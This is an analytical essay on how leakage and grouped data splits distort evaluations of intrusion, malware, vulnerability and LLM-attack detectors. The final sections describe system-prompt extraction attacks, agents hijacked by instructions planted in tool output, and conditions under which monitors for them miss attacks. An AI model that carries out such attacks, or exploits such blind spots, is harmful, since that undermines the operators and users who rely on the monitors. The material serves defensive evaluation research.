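When a team holds out a vulnerability, it can either train on the others in the same weakness class or hold them out too. If it holds out the shop system's SQL injection flaw and trains on the forum's, it tests whether one SQL injection helps the detector recognise another. If it holds out both, it tests whether attacks on the file-transfer server and the web framework help the detector recognise SQL injection, but it loses half of its attack records for training.

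The classes also overlap. Out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), in which a program writes past the end of a memory buffer, are a special case of the broader memory-error class CWE-119, and a single flaw can have both labels. A team that holds out only examples labeled CWE-787 may therefore leave closely related examples labeled CWE-119 in the training data.

*From CVE to CWE*, a June 2026 study, tests whether a detector fitted to some vulnerabilities also covers another in the same weakness class. It uses system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. The data come from six LID-DS-2021 scenarios in three classes, an average of two vulnerabilities per class, so the result for any one class is based on very little evidence.

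The detector trains only on normal behaviour, which changes what can leak. The training data contains no attacks, so no test attack can share a cause with one there. STIDE, an old method that Grimmer and colleagues use as a baseline, works this way. It collects the short sequences of system calls that occur in normal recordings and raises an alert when a program produces too many sequences that are not in the collection.

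Information about attacks can still leak into a detector through the choice of sequence length and alert threshold. If a team picks the values that catch the most attacks, then reports recall on those attacks or on others with the same cause, the result is a seen-cause score. The team can avoid this by setting the threshold from normal recordings alone.

Leakage can also distort the measured false-positive rate, because harmless records can be related to each other too. In LID-DS-2021, programs simulate the normal users, and only the timing of their actions comes from real web server logs, so the test probably understates the false alarms that real visitors would cause.

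When training data is contaminated, a shared vulnerability lowers the test score instead of inflating it. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) warns that if the supposedly normal recordings contain attacks, the detector may learn to regard them as normal. The detector then ignores test attacks that exploit the same vulnerability.

Class-level results are also hard to interpret because a different vulnerability is usually in a different program. Suppose a detector has learned the normal system calls of the shop system and is then tested on the forum program. Many of the forum's ordinary sequences will be new to it, so it may flag nearly every attack and nearly every honest visitor too. High recall would then not show that it can recognise SQL injection. The team could retrain the detector on the forum's normal behaviour, which would be sensible in practice,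 but then only the settings carry over from the shop system. A class-level result means little without the false-positive rate on the new program and a statement of what the team refitted.

### Attacks made of parts

Processor attacks show why one label per attack may not be enough. Modern processors guess which instructions a program will need next and run them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small and fast memory. Spectre attacks steer these guesses so that a secret leaves a trace, then read the trace through a cache channel. In Flush+Reload, one such channel, the attacker clears a piece of shared memory from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to reload. A fast load means the victim has used it.

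*PerSpectron* (Mirbagher-Ajorpaz, Pokam and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector that computes a weighted sum of 106 internal measurements of a simulated processor, such as cancelled instructions and reads from memory. The detector caught 91% of SpectreV2, a variant it was never trained on, and 94% of CacheOut, an attack that became public after the detector was developed.

Both attacks send their secrets out through Flush+Reload. If that channel was in the training data, the detector may have recognised the exit and not the new way in. The researchers anticipated this and varied the channels across three folds:

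| Fold | In training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meltdown, SpectreV1, Flush+Flush, Flush+Reload | SpectreRSB, SpectreV2, CacheOut, breakingKSLR, Prime+Probe |
| 2 | Meltdown, SpectreRSB, breakingKSLR, Flush+Flush, Prime+Probe | SpectreV1, SpectreV2, CacheOut, Flush+Reload |
| 3 | SpectreV1, SpectreRSB, Flush+Reload, Prime+Probe | SpectreV2, CacheOut, Meltdown, breakingKSLR, Flush+Flush |

Only fold 2 removes Flush+Reload from training. Even then, Meltdown and SpectreRSB remain, and such attacks also need a cache channel, often Flush+Reload. The 91% figure isn't broken down by fold, so we can't tell whether recall dropped when the channel was less familiar to the detector.

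Other related attacks also appear across the training and test sets. Every fold trains on at least one other Spectre variant, and fold 1 trains on Meltdown and tests on breakingKSLR, which is built on Meltdown. The result is good evidence that the detector can recognise a new variant of a known family when it knows the channel, but weaker evidence that it can recognise an attack whose family and channel are both new.

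The choice of measurements may also leak information about the held-out attacks. The researchers picked the 106 measurements from 1,159 for their correlation with a list of attacks, including several that are held out in the folds. If they picked them once, before making the folds, the average accuracy of 99.8% across folds is somewhat too high. SpectreV2 and CacheOut are not on that list, so this problem does not affect the 91% and 94% results.

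An attack that uses one method to get in and another to get out belongs to two groups, and a clean test of a new attack would exclude both groups from the training data. Because only a handful of attacks are known, this would leave little to train on.

### Several levels side by side in source code

Some detectors look for flaws in source code instead of attacks in traffic. The same CVE and CWE labels apply to those flaws, and researchers have compared several levels of grouping on one dataset.

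*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the dataset PrimeVul, described this leakage in earlier datasets. Those datasets collected functions from commits, the recorded changes to a program's code, that repaired a vulnerability, and then split the functions at random. In BigVul, a popular one, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions. A single commit often repaired the same flaw in several functions, which were then divided between the training and test sets. In another dataset, two commits for the same CVE ID produced two copies of one function, one in the training set and one in the test set.

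To build PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues removed duplicate functions, split the rest by commit date and kept all functions from the same commit together. StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 of 68.3% when trained and tested on BigVul. The BigVul-trained model's F1 fell to 3.1% on PrimeVul, where a version trained on PrimeVul reached 18.1%. Leakage can't explain the whole drop, since an earlier manual check had found only 25% of BigVul's vulnerable labels correct, and only 2.7% of the functions in PrimeVul's test set are vulnerable. Grouping by commit can also leave some leakage, because two commits that fix the same flaw in slightly different code could fall on opposite sides of the cut-off date.

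Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, grouped vulnerabilities at two levels. They combined PrimeVul with two other datasets and kept 8,065 pairs of vulnerable C or C++ code and its repaired version, all from seven classes of memory and resource weakness. Within each class, they clustered the repairs by the text of the changed lines, so a cluster roughly corresponds to one way of fixing one kind of mistake.

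They then set aside 845 pairs for testing. Some resemble the training data, some have a weakness class that appears in training but a repair pattern that does not, some come from projects they withheld entirely, and some concern CVEs disclosed in 2024. The table shows how often their main detector, a fine-tuned version of the code model CodeBERT, labelled both halves of a pair correctly.

| Test pairs | Number | Both halves right |
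|---|---|---|
| Random pairs and seen patterns, combined | 398 | 39.5% |
| New pattern, known weakness class | 178 | 22.5% |
| Later CVEs | 121 | 19.8% |
| New projects | 148 | 18.9% |

The detector does clearly better on familiar code than on any of the three unfamiliar groups. The differences between those three are too small to rank them, since 22.5% of 178 pairs is 40 pairs and 18.9% of 148 is 28. Knowing the weakness class therefore didn't help measurably, at least for this detector.

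Ievtushenko and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar groups fall below the 25% that independent guessing would give, and conclude that the detector systematically misjudges the repairs. The accuracy figures suggest a milder reading. Accuracy counts each half separately, so chance is 50%, and the detector reached 57.4% on later CVEs and 51.7% on new projects. (Its overall accuracy of 61.4% implies an average of about 65% on the remaining groups.) From the two kinds of score together, it is possible to work out what happened to the pairs:

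| | Both right | Both wrong | Same answer for both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later CVEs, 121 pairs | 24 | 6 | 91 |
| New projects, 148 pairs | 28 | 23 | 97 |

The detector usually gave a flaw and its repair the same answer, so the pair could not count as correct. When it gave them different answers, it was right four times out of five on later CVEs but little better than chance on new projects. A date split and a project split can therefore give almost the same pair score for different reasons.

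The way the researchers built the groups may explain this. They first withheld whole projects, then took the 2024 CVEs from the remaining ones. The later CVEs can therefore come from projects the detector trained on, with familiar names and coding habits, and a withheld project may contain repair patterns that are common elsewhere. Each group can still resemble the training data in some ways. Scores on the familiar group could also be slightly inflated. The stated rule keeps each flaw with its own repair, but several functions repaired for one CVE may still have ended up in both training and test data.

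Accuracy on a known weakness class also depends heavily on which class it is. It was 72.2% on out-of-bounds writes but 54.2% on use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, even though there were 1,636 training examples of use-after-free errors.

### Splitting by date

Splitting the data by date avoids the argument about labels. The detector is trained on everything before a cut-off and tested on everything after it, which matches how it would be used in deployment. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued for this approach to malware detection in *TESSERACT*, at a time when studies of Android apps were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99. They argued that incorrect time splits inflated such results by creating impossible situations, such as a detector being trained on next year's malware and tested on last year's.

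The extended version of *TESSERACT*, by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), covers 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. By default, the researchers train on apps from 2014 and test on apps from the later years. Performance fell by up to 50% once they removed the bias from both time and unrealistic proportions of malware, so the drop can't be attributed to time alone.

Testing in time order takes more than sorting the attacks by date. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) also draws its malicious and harmless test files from the same weeks. Otherwise, a detector could learn that files from a certain period tend to be malicious, much as the IoT detectors learned from timestamps. The study also fits its settings and thresholds before the test period begins.

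Splitting by date still puts attacks with the same cause in both the training and test sets when that cause remains active past the cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 1 April, a campaign that runs from March to May will supply records to both. Kan and colleagues note that one variant of a malware family in training may be enough to identify many variants in the test. This overlap is realistic when forecasting next month's overall recall, because old families will keep circulating after deployment, but it makes the score a misleading measure of performance on new causes.

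Removing duplicate files doesn't eliminate leakage. The Windows study drops exact copies across the cut-off but keeps near-copies from different weeks. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audits datasets of pictures made from programs' bytes, which classifiers use to identify each program's type or family. In one dataset, no file appeared twice, yet 14.9% of the test pictures were identical to a training picture, because two apps can contain the same code and differ only in details such as a signing certificate.

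When Larson and Leach split their data by date, 2.3% of test pictures had a near-copy in training, compared with about 18% under random splits. Accuracy was 20.6% with the date split and 45.4% with a random split. The drop reflects both the smaller number of near-copies and real changes in malware over time, and a date split alone can't separate the two.

Some researchers therefore combine date and family. *AndroTruth* (2025) divides later malware by whether its family was present in the training period. *EMBER2024* (2025) tests on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from its training data, mixed with 303,000 harmless files. Its LightGBM detector reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.01. Although that score is strong, *EMBER2024* concludes that detection clearly degrades on new families and holds up well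 on new versions of old ones.

Labels can also change over time. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) examines code that people believed harmless until someone found a flaw in it. If a dataset gives such code its current label, a detector trained on "2019 data" learns from information that nobody had in 2019. A strict date split uses the labels that were available at the cut-off, even if some were later found to be wrong.

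### Does a withheld category stand in for a zero-day?

Researchers often withhold one category of attack from training, such as denial of service, and call the result zero-day detection. Jibunoh and colleagues object to this. They define a zero-day attack as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw in hardware, firmware or software, and they require evidence that someone exploited the flaw before the vendor or the public knew of it. A new technique for exploiting a known flaw does not qualify, even if it looks unfamiliar to a detector.

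Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. An attacker could supply text that made the library fetch and run code from elsewhere. Attackers had long wanted to run code on other people's servers, and only this way of doing it was new. About 71% of the flaws in the 937 zero-day records they collected were memory corruption, a long-established kind of error.

Withholding a CIC-IDS2017 category from training reverses this situation, because the behaviour is new to the detector while the vulnerability, if there is one, may be years old. The categories include floods, port scans and password guessing, which mostly need no unknown flaw. Zaro's held-out families are therefore a fair test of unfamiliar behaviour, but the 23% to 76% recall there does not estimate recall on zero-day attacks. That recall could be higher, because many zero-day attacks follow familiar patterns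 once they begin.

It could also be lower. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that attacks such as Spectre, Meltdown and Heartbleed (a flaw that exposed servers' memory) often look statistically normal. Whether they do depends on what the detector measures. A summary of network connections might show nothing unusual during a Spectre attack, but PerSpectron's processor measurements did show unusual activity. The features have to record the familiar stage of the attack.

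A test that imitates a zero-day more closely would withhold one vulnerability, keep others of its class, and use only training data from before the flaw became public. That data could still contain attacks on the flaw that nobody noticed at the time. Jibunoh and colleagues cite research in which zero-day flaws stayed undetected for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Any attack on the flaw recorded during those months would probably have been labelled as harmless traffic. Deleting those records makes the test too easy, and labelling them as attacks makes it easier still. A realistic test would keep them with the wrong label, so that the detector has to recognise an attack that is labelled harmless in its training data.

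## Is the whole drop due to leakage?

Leakage often explains only part of the drop. A grouped split removes leakage, but it also changes how much data the detector trains on, which attacks it has to catch and sometimes which harmless traffic it sees. Any of these changes can lower the score. The measured inflation combines their effects with that of leakage, and separating them takes extra tests.

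### What else a grouped split changes

When one vulnerability is held out, the detector trains on fewer records and fewer vulnerabilities. In the running example, a random five-fold split trains on 4,000 attack requests against four vulnerabilities, while holding out one vulnerability leaves 3,750 requests against three.

The team can control for this by training two detectors on 3,000 attack requests each, 1,000 for each of three vulnerabilities, with the forum program's vulnerability included for only one detector. The team then tests both on the same 250 forum requests, which neither has trained on. Because the detectors train on the same number of requests and vulnerabilities, the gap between their scores is roughly the benefit of having seen the forum flaw. Islam and Shihavuddin's matched-training check on the power-grid data used similar logic.

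Scores may also drop because the held-out group is harder than the others or has wrong labels. The team can check by training and testing a detector within that group alone. If it still does badly, the cause is unreliable labels or features that don't capture the attack, rather than leakage. Campos's held-out scores rose sharply on the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, so data faults can account for much of the drop.

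The ratio of attacks to harmless requests also changes, and this affects F1. The example detector had an F1 of 0.75 on a fold with 1,000 attacks and 50,000 harmless requests. If the held-out group contains only 50 attacks, the same detector has an F1 of 0.15, because it still raises 500 false alarms. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on this ratio.

Holding out a day, a network or a dataset usually brings in new harmless traffic as well as new attacks. The team can test the new attacks with familiar harmless records, and familiar attacks with the new harmless records, to see which lowers the score more.

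Even after these controls, the score may be low because the new attack has nothing in common with the known ones. No control can remove this explanation, because the low score is then correct. The team can only confirm it, which they do by adding a few examples of the new attack to the training data. If the score jumps, as it did when Akhi added 24 encoded and split prompts, the features already contained enough information to detect the attack, but the detector had not learned to use it.

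### A new attack, or a change in familiar traffic?

These two need different remedies, although people call both "drift". *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) separates them by splitting CIC-IDS2018 in three ways. After cleaning, the dataset has 875,951 flows in 15 classes. The models are a random forest, LightGBM and a small neural network.

| Training data | Test data | Macro-F1 |
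|---|---|---|
| Random 60% | The other 40% | 0.79–0.82 |
| Earliest 60% of each class | Latest 40% of each class | 0.79–0.82 |
| Earliest 60% of all flows | Latest 40% of all flows | about 0.02 |

Splitting each class by time, which tests the detectors on later traffic from attack types they have trained on, barely lowered their scores. Splitting the whole dataset by time puts seven attack types entirely after the cut-off, and the random forest recognised none of them. The collapse therefore comes from attack types missing from the training data, not from gradual change in familiar ones.

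The 0.02 score is partly built into the test, because each model had to name the type of attack. A classifier can't name a type it never trained on, so it would score zero on those seven types even if it flagged every flow as some kind of attack. But the random forest also labelled many attacks as harmless. It correctly passed 99.9% of harmless flows, yet its macro-F1 of 0.021 over 15 classes means its F1 for the harmless class was at most 0.32. Both can be true only if at least about four-fifths of the flows it called harmless were attacks.

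The agreement between the random split and the split by time within classes doesn't rule out leakage. Different attacks in this dataset ran on different days, so the earliest 60% and the latest 40% of a class may well belong to the same campaign. The researcher also trained a model on randomly reassigned labels, got a macro-F1 of 0.065, about what guessing gives, and concluded that nothing leaked. That check can catch some programming errors, but it can't detect leakage through siblings, because a near-copy in the training data helps only if it carries the right label, and shuffling removes that label.

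To study a change in familiar traffic, the researcher trained a random forest on the harmless and distributed denial-of-service flows in CIC-IDS2018, then tested it on CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset from the same institute with two recording days. The detector did slightly worse than chance on both days.

The researcher then measured how far each feature had moved, using the population stability index. It sorts the old values of a feature into ten bins of equal size. If a_i is the share of the old data in bin i and b_i is the share of the new data there, then:

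PSI = Σ (a_i − b_i) × ln(a_i / b_i)

By convention, an index of 0.25 or more counts as severe, and 36 of the 45 shared features passed that mark. But harmless flows made up 38% of the old data and only 3% of the new, and a change in the mix of harmless and attack flows can produce a large index by itself. Suppose 90% of harmless flows and 10% of attack flows are short in both datasets. Short flows then make up 40.4% of the old data and 12.4% of the new. With two bins, short and long, the index is 0.44, although neither the harmless flows nor the attacks have changed. Computing the index separately for harmless and attack flows would avoid this.

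Next, the researcher adjusted the detector's scores using the earliest 1% to 10% of the new flows and their labels, without retraining. The table shows the correlation between predictions and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Recording day in CIC-DDoS2019 | Before adjustment | Best after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Training day | −0.04 | 0.26 |
| Testing day | −0.08 | 0.71 |

On the testing day, the detector ranked attacks above harmless flows fairly well from the start, and only its threshold was wrong. On the training day, its ranking was barely better than chance, which changing the threshold cannot fix. A small labelled sample of the new data can therefore show whether a detector can no longer tell attacks from harmless flows or only needs a new threshold. This check requires the team to have already collected and labelled some of the new attacks.

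### Training on one attack, testing on another

*Detecting Novel Application Layer Cybervariants using Supervised Learning* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) found that the drop from training a detector on one attack and testing it on another differs when the two attacks are swapped. If the drop came only from how different the attacks are, it should be about the same in both directions.

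They rebuilt CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018 from the raw recordings, so that each record is one exchange between a client and a web server, with 103 features such as the length of the requested address. They trained four kinds of model on harmless traffic plus one or more variants of an attack, and tested them on a variant that was missing from training. The variants were three web attacks and several denial-of-service tools. Two pairs show the asymmetry most clearly:

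| Data and model | Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, naive Bayes | Cross-site scripting | Password guessing | 0.967 |
| 2017, naive Bayes | Password guessing | Cross-site scripting | at most 0.140 |
| 2018, nearest neighbours | HOIC | LOIC | 0.985 |
| 2018, nearest neighbours | LOIC | HOIC | at most 0.500 |

(Cross-site scripting plants malicious code in a web page, and HOIC and LOIC are tools for flooding a server. The "at most" figures are each model's best result on that attack from any combination of the other variants.)

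The mix of classes can't explain the web result. The 2017 data have four times as many password-guessing records as cross-site scripting records, which affects F1, but a detector with the recall and false-positive rate behind the 0.967 would still have scored at least 0.88 on the rarer attack. A more likely explanation is that a detector learns a boundary between one attack and harmless traffic. A boundary drawn around a varied attack may also include a narrower one, but a boundary around the narrow attack leaves out most of the varied one. A held-out score therefore depends on which attacks remain in training as well as on which one is missing, so a test on a single held-out attack is weak evidence of how the detector performs in general.

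Adding variants to the training data didn't always help either. For each denial-of-service tool, van de Bijl and colleagues trained on all 31 combinations of the other five. On the 2017 data, training on Hulk alone gave the best F1 on LOIC (0.999) and GoldenEye (0.821). In the 11 cases where any combination worked, the best one contained two tools on average and never all five.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. Only one of the 31 combinations contains all five tools, so that combination would rarely come first even if extra variants did no harm. The researchers also picked the winners by their test scores, which a team can't do for an attack it hasn't seen. Still, the result is a reason to check before blaming a low held-out score on a shortage of causes.

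The study also includes the within-group check, in which the researchers trained and tested each model on the same variant. They suggested that this score could be an upper limit for detecting the variant as new. The check is sometimes useful. For example, nearest neighbours scored 0.08 on SQL injection in the 2017 data even after training on some of it, so its score of zero with SQL injection held out is not evidence that novelty caused the failure. The whole dataset had only 12 SQL injection records.

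But the within-group score isn't a true upper limit. Naive Bayes scored 0.571 on password guessing when trained on password guessing, and 0.967 when trained on cross-site scripting. Most of the other models have within-group scores close to 1, but the researchers split the records at random, so near-copies in the training and test sets may have inflated those scores.

Attacks with the same name weren't interchangeable between the two datasets, so a shared label doesn't guarantee that two sets of records have the same cause. Except for Slowloris, models trained on a denial-of-service tool in the 2017 data almost never recognised the same tool in the 2018 data. The researchers at Ghent University had more success with denial of service when they trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data.

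### How many attacks are new?

Grouped splits have a more basic weakness as forecasts, which is that a detector doesn't face only new attacks. If most attacks exploit flaws that were in the training data, the seen-cause score matters more than the unseen-cause score. Let q be the share of attacks in deployment whose cause is new. Then:

expected recall = (1 − q) × seen-cause score + q × unseen-cause score

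With scores of 0.98 and 0.55 and q = 0.3, this gives 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.85. At q = 0.05 it gives 0.96, and at q = 0.7 it gives 0.68. The calculation is the same as for a random split, except that the weights now depend on the attacks a network receives instead of how the dataset was shuffled.

There is good evidence that attackers reuse old flaws. GreyNoise's *2026 State of the Edge Report* (2026) covers 2.97 billion malicious sessions that the company recorded in the second half of 2025. Vulnerabilities from before 2015 drew 7.3 million sessions, four times as many as those from 2023 and 2024. One flaw from 1999 accounts for most of the 7.3 million, though, and without it the ratio would be less than two to one. The company's *2025 Mass Internet Exploitation Report* (2025) found that 40% of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2024 were at least four years old. Microsoft security researchers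 Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) also find that exploitation concentrates in a small subset of vulnerabilities, in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*.

An old vulnerability isn't necessarily one that a detector has seen attacked, however. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026:

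| Time from publication to first evidence of exploitation | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| Up to a month | 75 | 15% |
| One month to a year | 156 | 32% |
| One to four years | 93 | 19% |
| More than four years | 55 | 11% |

The 55 flaws in the last row are old, but VulnCheck knew of no recorded attacks against them that a team could have trained on. They were therefore as new to a detector as the 116 flaws in the first row.

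*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a study by the security company Rapid7 that found a much faster pace than VulnCheck did. VulnCheck's figure is only 39% within a month, so the two companies are presumably counting different vulnerabilities.

q therefore depends on what the team counts. Weighted by traffic, it is probably small most of the time, because scans for old flaws far outnumber everything else, but it can rise quickly when a flaw like the one in React appears. q also depends on how the team groups the data. GreyNoise found that 52% of remote code execution attempts came from addresses it had never seen before, so attacks on known vulnerabilities often come from new addresses.

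Weighting by traffic may also be wrong. A server that was patched years ago loses nothing when a detector misses a scan for a flaw from 1999. Many networks also run signature-based systems, which catch most familiar attacks. Suppose signatures stop 90% of seen-cause attacks and no new-cause attacks, and q is 0.3. Then 7 seen-cause attacks get past the signatures for every 30 new-cause ones, so q among the remaining attacks is 0.81. If the detector does as well on the seen-cause attacks that signatures miss as on the rest, its recall on the remaining attacks is 0.63, not 0.85. The more a team relies on other defences for known attacks, the closer the recall relevant to it is to the grouped score.

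### The same dispute about maps

Ecologists have argued about this for years. They map quantities such as forest biomass from a limited number of measured sites and estimate the error by cross-validation. Nearby sites resemble each other, so Roberts and colleagues, among others, recommended holding out whole areas, which is called spatial cross-validation. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) object in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that this makes maps look much worse than they are.

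They tested the claim on a 928 by 1,642 kilometre rectangle of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth so they could compute any model's real error. Then they drew 500 grid cells, trained a random forest on them, and estimated its error in several ways. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the cells.

Random cross-validation came close to the true error when the cells were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Both kinds of spatial cross-validation overestimated the error in every case, one of them severely.

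The reason is that the spatial methods kept training cells about 350 kilometres away from test cells, so they mostly measured how well the model predicts places far from any measurement. The map has few such places, because with 500 cells spread evenly over that area, neighbouring cells are about 55 kilometres apart.

Wadoux and colleagues conclude that the only sound method is a probability sample, meaning new sites chosen at random, each with a known chance of selection. Such a sample is often too expensive. The following year, a group that included all four critics took up the clustered case in which random cross-validation had failed, in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022). Nowosad and Meyer (2026) write that everyone accepts the probability sample as the ideal, but that there is still no agreement on what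 to do without one.

Attack data are closer to the clustered case than to the evenly spread one. The 5,000 attack requests in the running example form four tight clusters, and nobody can draw a probability sample of attacks that haven't happened yet. The critics' own results are therefore evidence against a random split here. But their objection to grouped splits still applies, because a grouped split tests the detector only on attacks far from its training data. In effect, a random split sets q to 0 and a grouped split sets it to 1, while q for most networks is somewhere in between.

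### A detector that lost almost nothing

A high held-out score needs the same scrutiny as a low one. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested AdvGuard, a detector of system-prompt theft, by holding out four attack families in turn. Each test had about 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless cases. AdvGuard caught 99.98% of attacks from the families it hadn't trained on, missing one in about 4,000, and raised no false alarms.

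Here, each case is a cluster of queries, not a single prompt. AdvGuard compares each query in a session with the earlier ones and links it to the most similar one if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request therefore creates a growing cluster. A small neural network then classifies the cluster by how similar the linked queries are and how the links are arranged.

The four families write their queries in different ways: one paraphrases, one optimises the wording, one trains an AI agent to write them and one mutates existing prompts. But all four are programs that send many similar queries, which is the pattern AdvGuard is meant to detect. When one family is held out, the training data still contains that pattern from the other three.

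AdvGuard also needs the repetition. When the researchers ran it on clusters of only 5 queries, it caught 45% of attacks, compared with 98% at its normal minimum of 30. For shorter attacks, it relies on a separate model that classifies one prompt at a time. That model alone caught 69% of the attacks in one set of tests and at least 95% in another.

The harmless side of the test was even easier. The researchers held out attack families but split the harmless prompts at random, so the training and test prompts came from the same collections. In their main tests, those collections consist largely of one-off items, such as school maths problems and film reviews, which are unlikely to form long chains. The researchers acknowledge that honest users do form such chains when they revise an essay or fix a program.

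In another test, they mixed all four families into WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Recall was still 98%, but the false-positive rate was 3.4%. One query in ten was an attack, and about one alert in four was false. If only one query in 1,000 were an attack, the same rates would give about 35 false alarms for each attack caught.

The 99.98% is probably a fair estimate of how well AdvGuard would do against a fifth tool that sends many similar queries, in an application where legitimate users rarely do so. A harder test would remove the repetition by using attackers who ask only once or spread their queries over several accounts, and would keep whole collections of real conversations out of training.

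## Do held-out scores predict performance on new attacks?

A held-out score predicts performance well only on attacks that are new in the same way as the held-out ones. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much this matters by testing the same detectors on attacks that were new in different ways.

The detectors look for AI agents hijacked by instructions planted in a tool's output. Each one scores the record of a finished session, so it can alert an analyst to a hijack but not prevent it. The training data come from AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 sessions that a language model generated, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The agent is hijacked in 5,536 of them. Another 4,000 are ordinary harmless sessions, 1,500 are hard negatives (harmless sessions that resemble attacks) and 1,500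 are failed attacks, which count as harmless in training.

| Detector | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Behaviour model | Ten measures, such as the number of steps, the variety of tools and the length of their responses |
| Combined model | The same ten measures, plus how often the agent called each tool |
| Sequence model | The same ten measures, plus the order of the tool calls |
| Embedding model | The meaning of each step's full text |
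| Word model | The words and two-word phrases in each step's full text |
| Monitor | Tool names and arguments, which a general-purpose language model judges |

The first two and the word model are logistic regressions, and the other two trained detectors are small neural networks. The monitor is AlignmentCheck, a tool released by Meta that uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues did not train it on any of their data.

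### New worlds, new tasks and new tools

Every AgentDrift session takes place in a "world", a made-up user with an email address, a company, contacts and a date. Under the dataset's own split, 99.3% of test sessions share their world with a training session. Keeping each world on one side of the split removes this possible leak, but it did not reliably lower AUROC in any of 25 comparisons. Holding out 35 tasks also had little effect. The combined model's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence model's fell by 0.020, and both changes could be chance.

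Zavrak's metadata detector, by contrast, did much worse on new tasks, probably because they tended to involve new tools. All the tasks in an AgentDrift domain share one set of tools, so a new task in the same domain involves no new tools.

Abbasi and colleagues therefore measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test data that go to a tool present in training:

tool coverage = test calls to known tools / all test calls

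They lowered it gradually by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools at test time, which left the sessions otherwise unchanged. The behaviour model ignores tool names, so its AUROC stayed at 0.830.

| Tool coverage | Behaviour model | Combined model | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

The ranking at zero coverage is the reverse of the ranking at full coverage. The combined model had lost its lead over the behaviour model by 48% coverage, where it scored 0.825, and the sequence model fell below the combined model somewhere between 78% and 48%. If an organisation replaced half its agents' tools, its best detector could therefore become its worst.

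Holding out a whole domain and all its tools had a similar effect. The sequence model scored between 0.915 and 0.966 on each domain when it had trained on all the domains, and between 0.639 and 0.736 when that domain was held out. The behaviour model's scores barely changed in any domain.

### Why unfamiliar tools reversed the ranking

Both failures come from inputs that the models never received in training. The combined model adds up three parts:

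score = tool part + behaviour part + constant

The score is in log-odds, so adding 1 to it multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about 2.7. When every tool in a session is new, all the tool counts are zero. The tool part of the score is then the same for every session, between 1.65 and 1.90 depending on the held-out domain. This multiplies the estimated odds by five to seven compared with an average training session, which raises the score of every session in the new domain.

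A number that is the same for all sessions can't affect their ranking, so the ranking now depends only on the behaviour part. But the model's behaviour weights were trained to work alongside the tool counts. Without the counts, they rank sessions worse than the weights of the behaviour model, which was trained without tool counts.

The sequence model represents every unknown tool with the same placeholder. No training session contains an unknown tool, so the model's response to the placeholder is more or less arbitrary. On harmless sessions from held-out domains, the tool part of the model added about 6.5 more log-odds than on harmless training sessions, a factor of nearly 700 in the odds.

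The remedy is to train the model with some tools missing. Abbasi and colleagues replaced a random 20% of the tools in the sequence model's training data with the placeholder, a technique called dropout. The retrained model scored 0.794 at zero coverage, compared with 0.674 before, and between 0.747 and 0.870 in the held-out domains. When all the tools were known, its AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.936 before. For the combined model, they added a second copy of the training data with the tool counts set to zero, and its ranking became almost identical to the behaviour model's.

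Much of the drop was therefore not due to the difficulty of the new domains. The researchers recovered that part of the score without new attacks or data, and a team that saw only the original held-out score might have abandoned a sound detector. AgentDrift is an extreme case, though, because its domains share no tools. When the researchers held out one group of tasks at a time on a second benchmark, the combined model did not consistently score below the behaviour model.

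### A second benchmark

The second benchmark was AgentDojo, on which Liu tested PIGuard. The researchers used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions recorded from five commercial language models. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%. The table gives AUROCs, with a range where each of five domains was held out in turn.

| Detector | AgentDrift, known tools | AgentDrift, new domain | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
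|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.79–0.90 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.74–0.86 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding model | 0.998 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word model | 0.999 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
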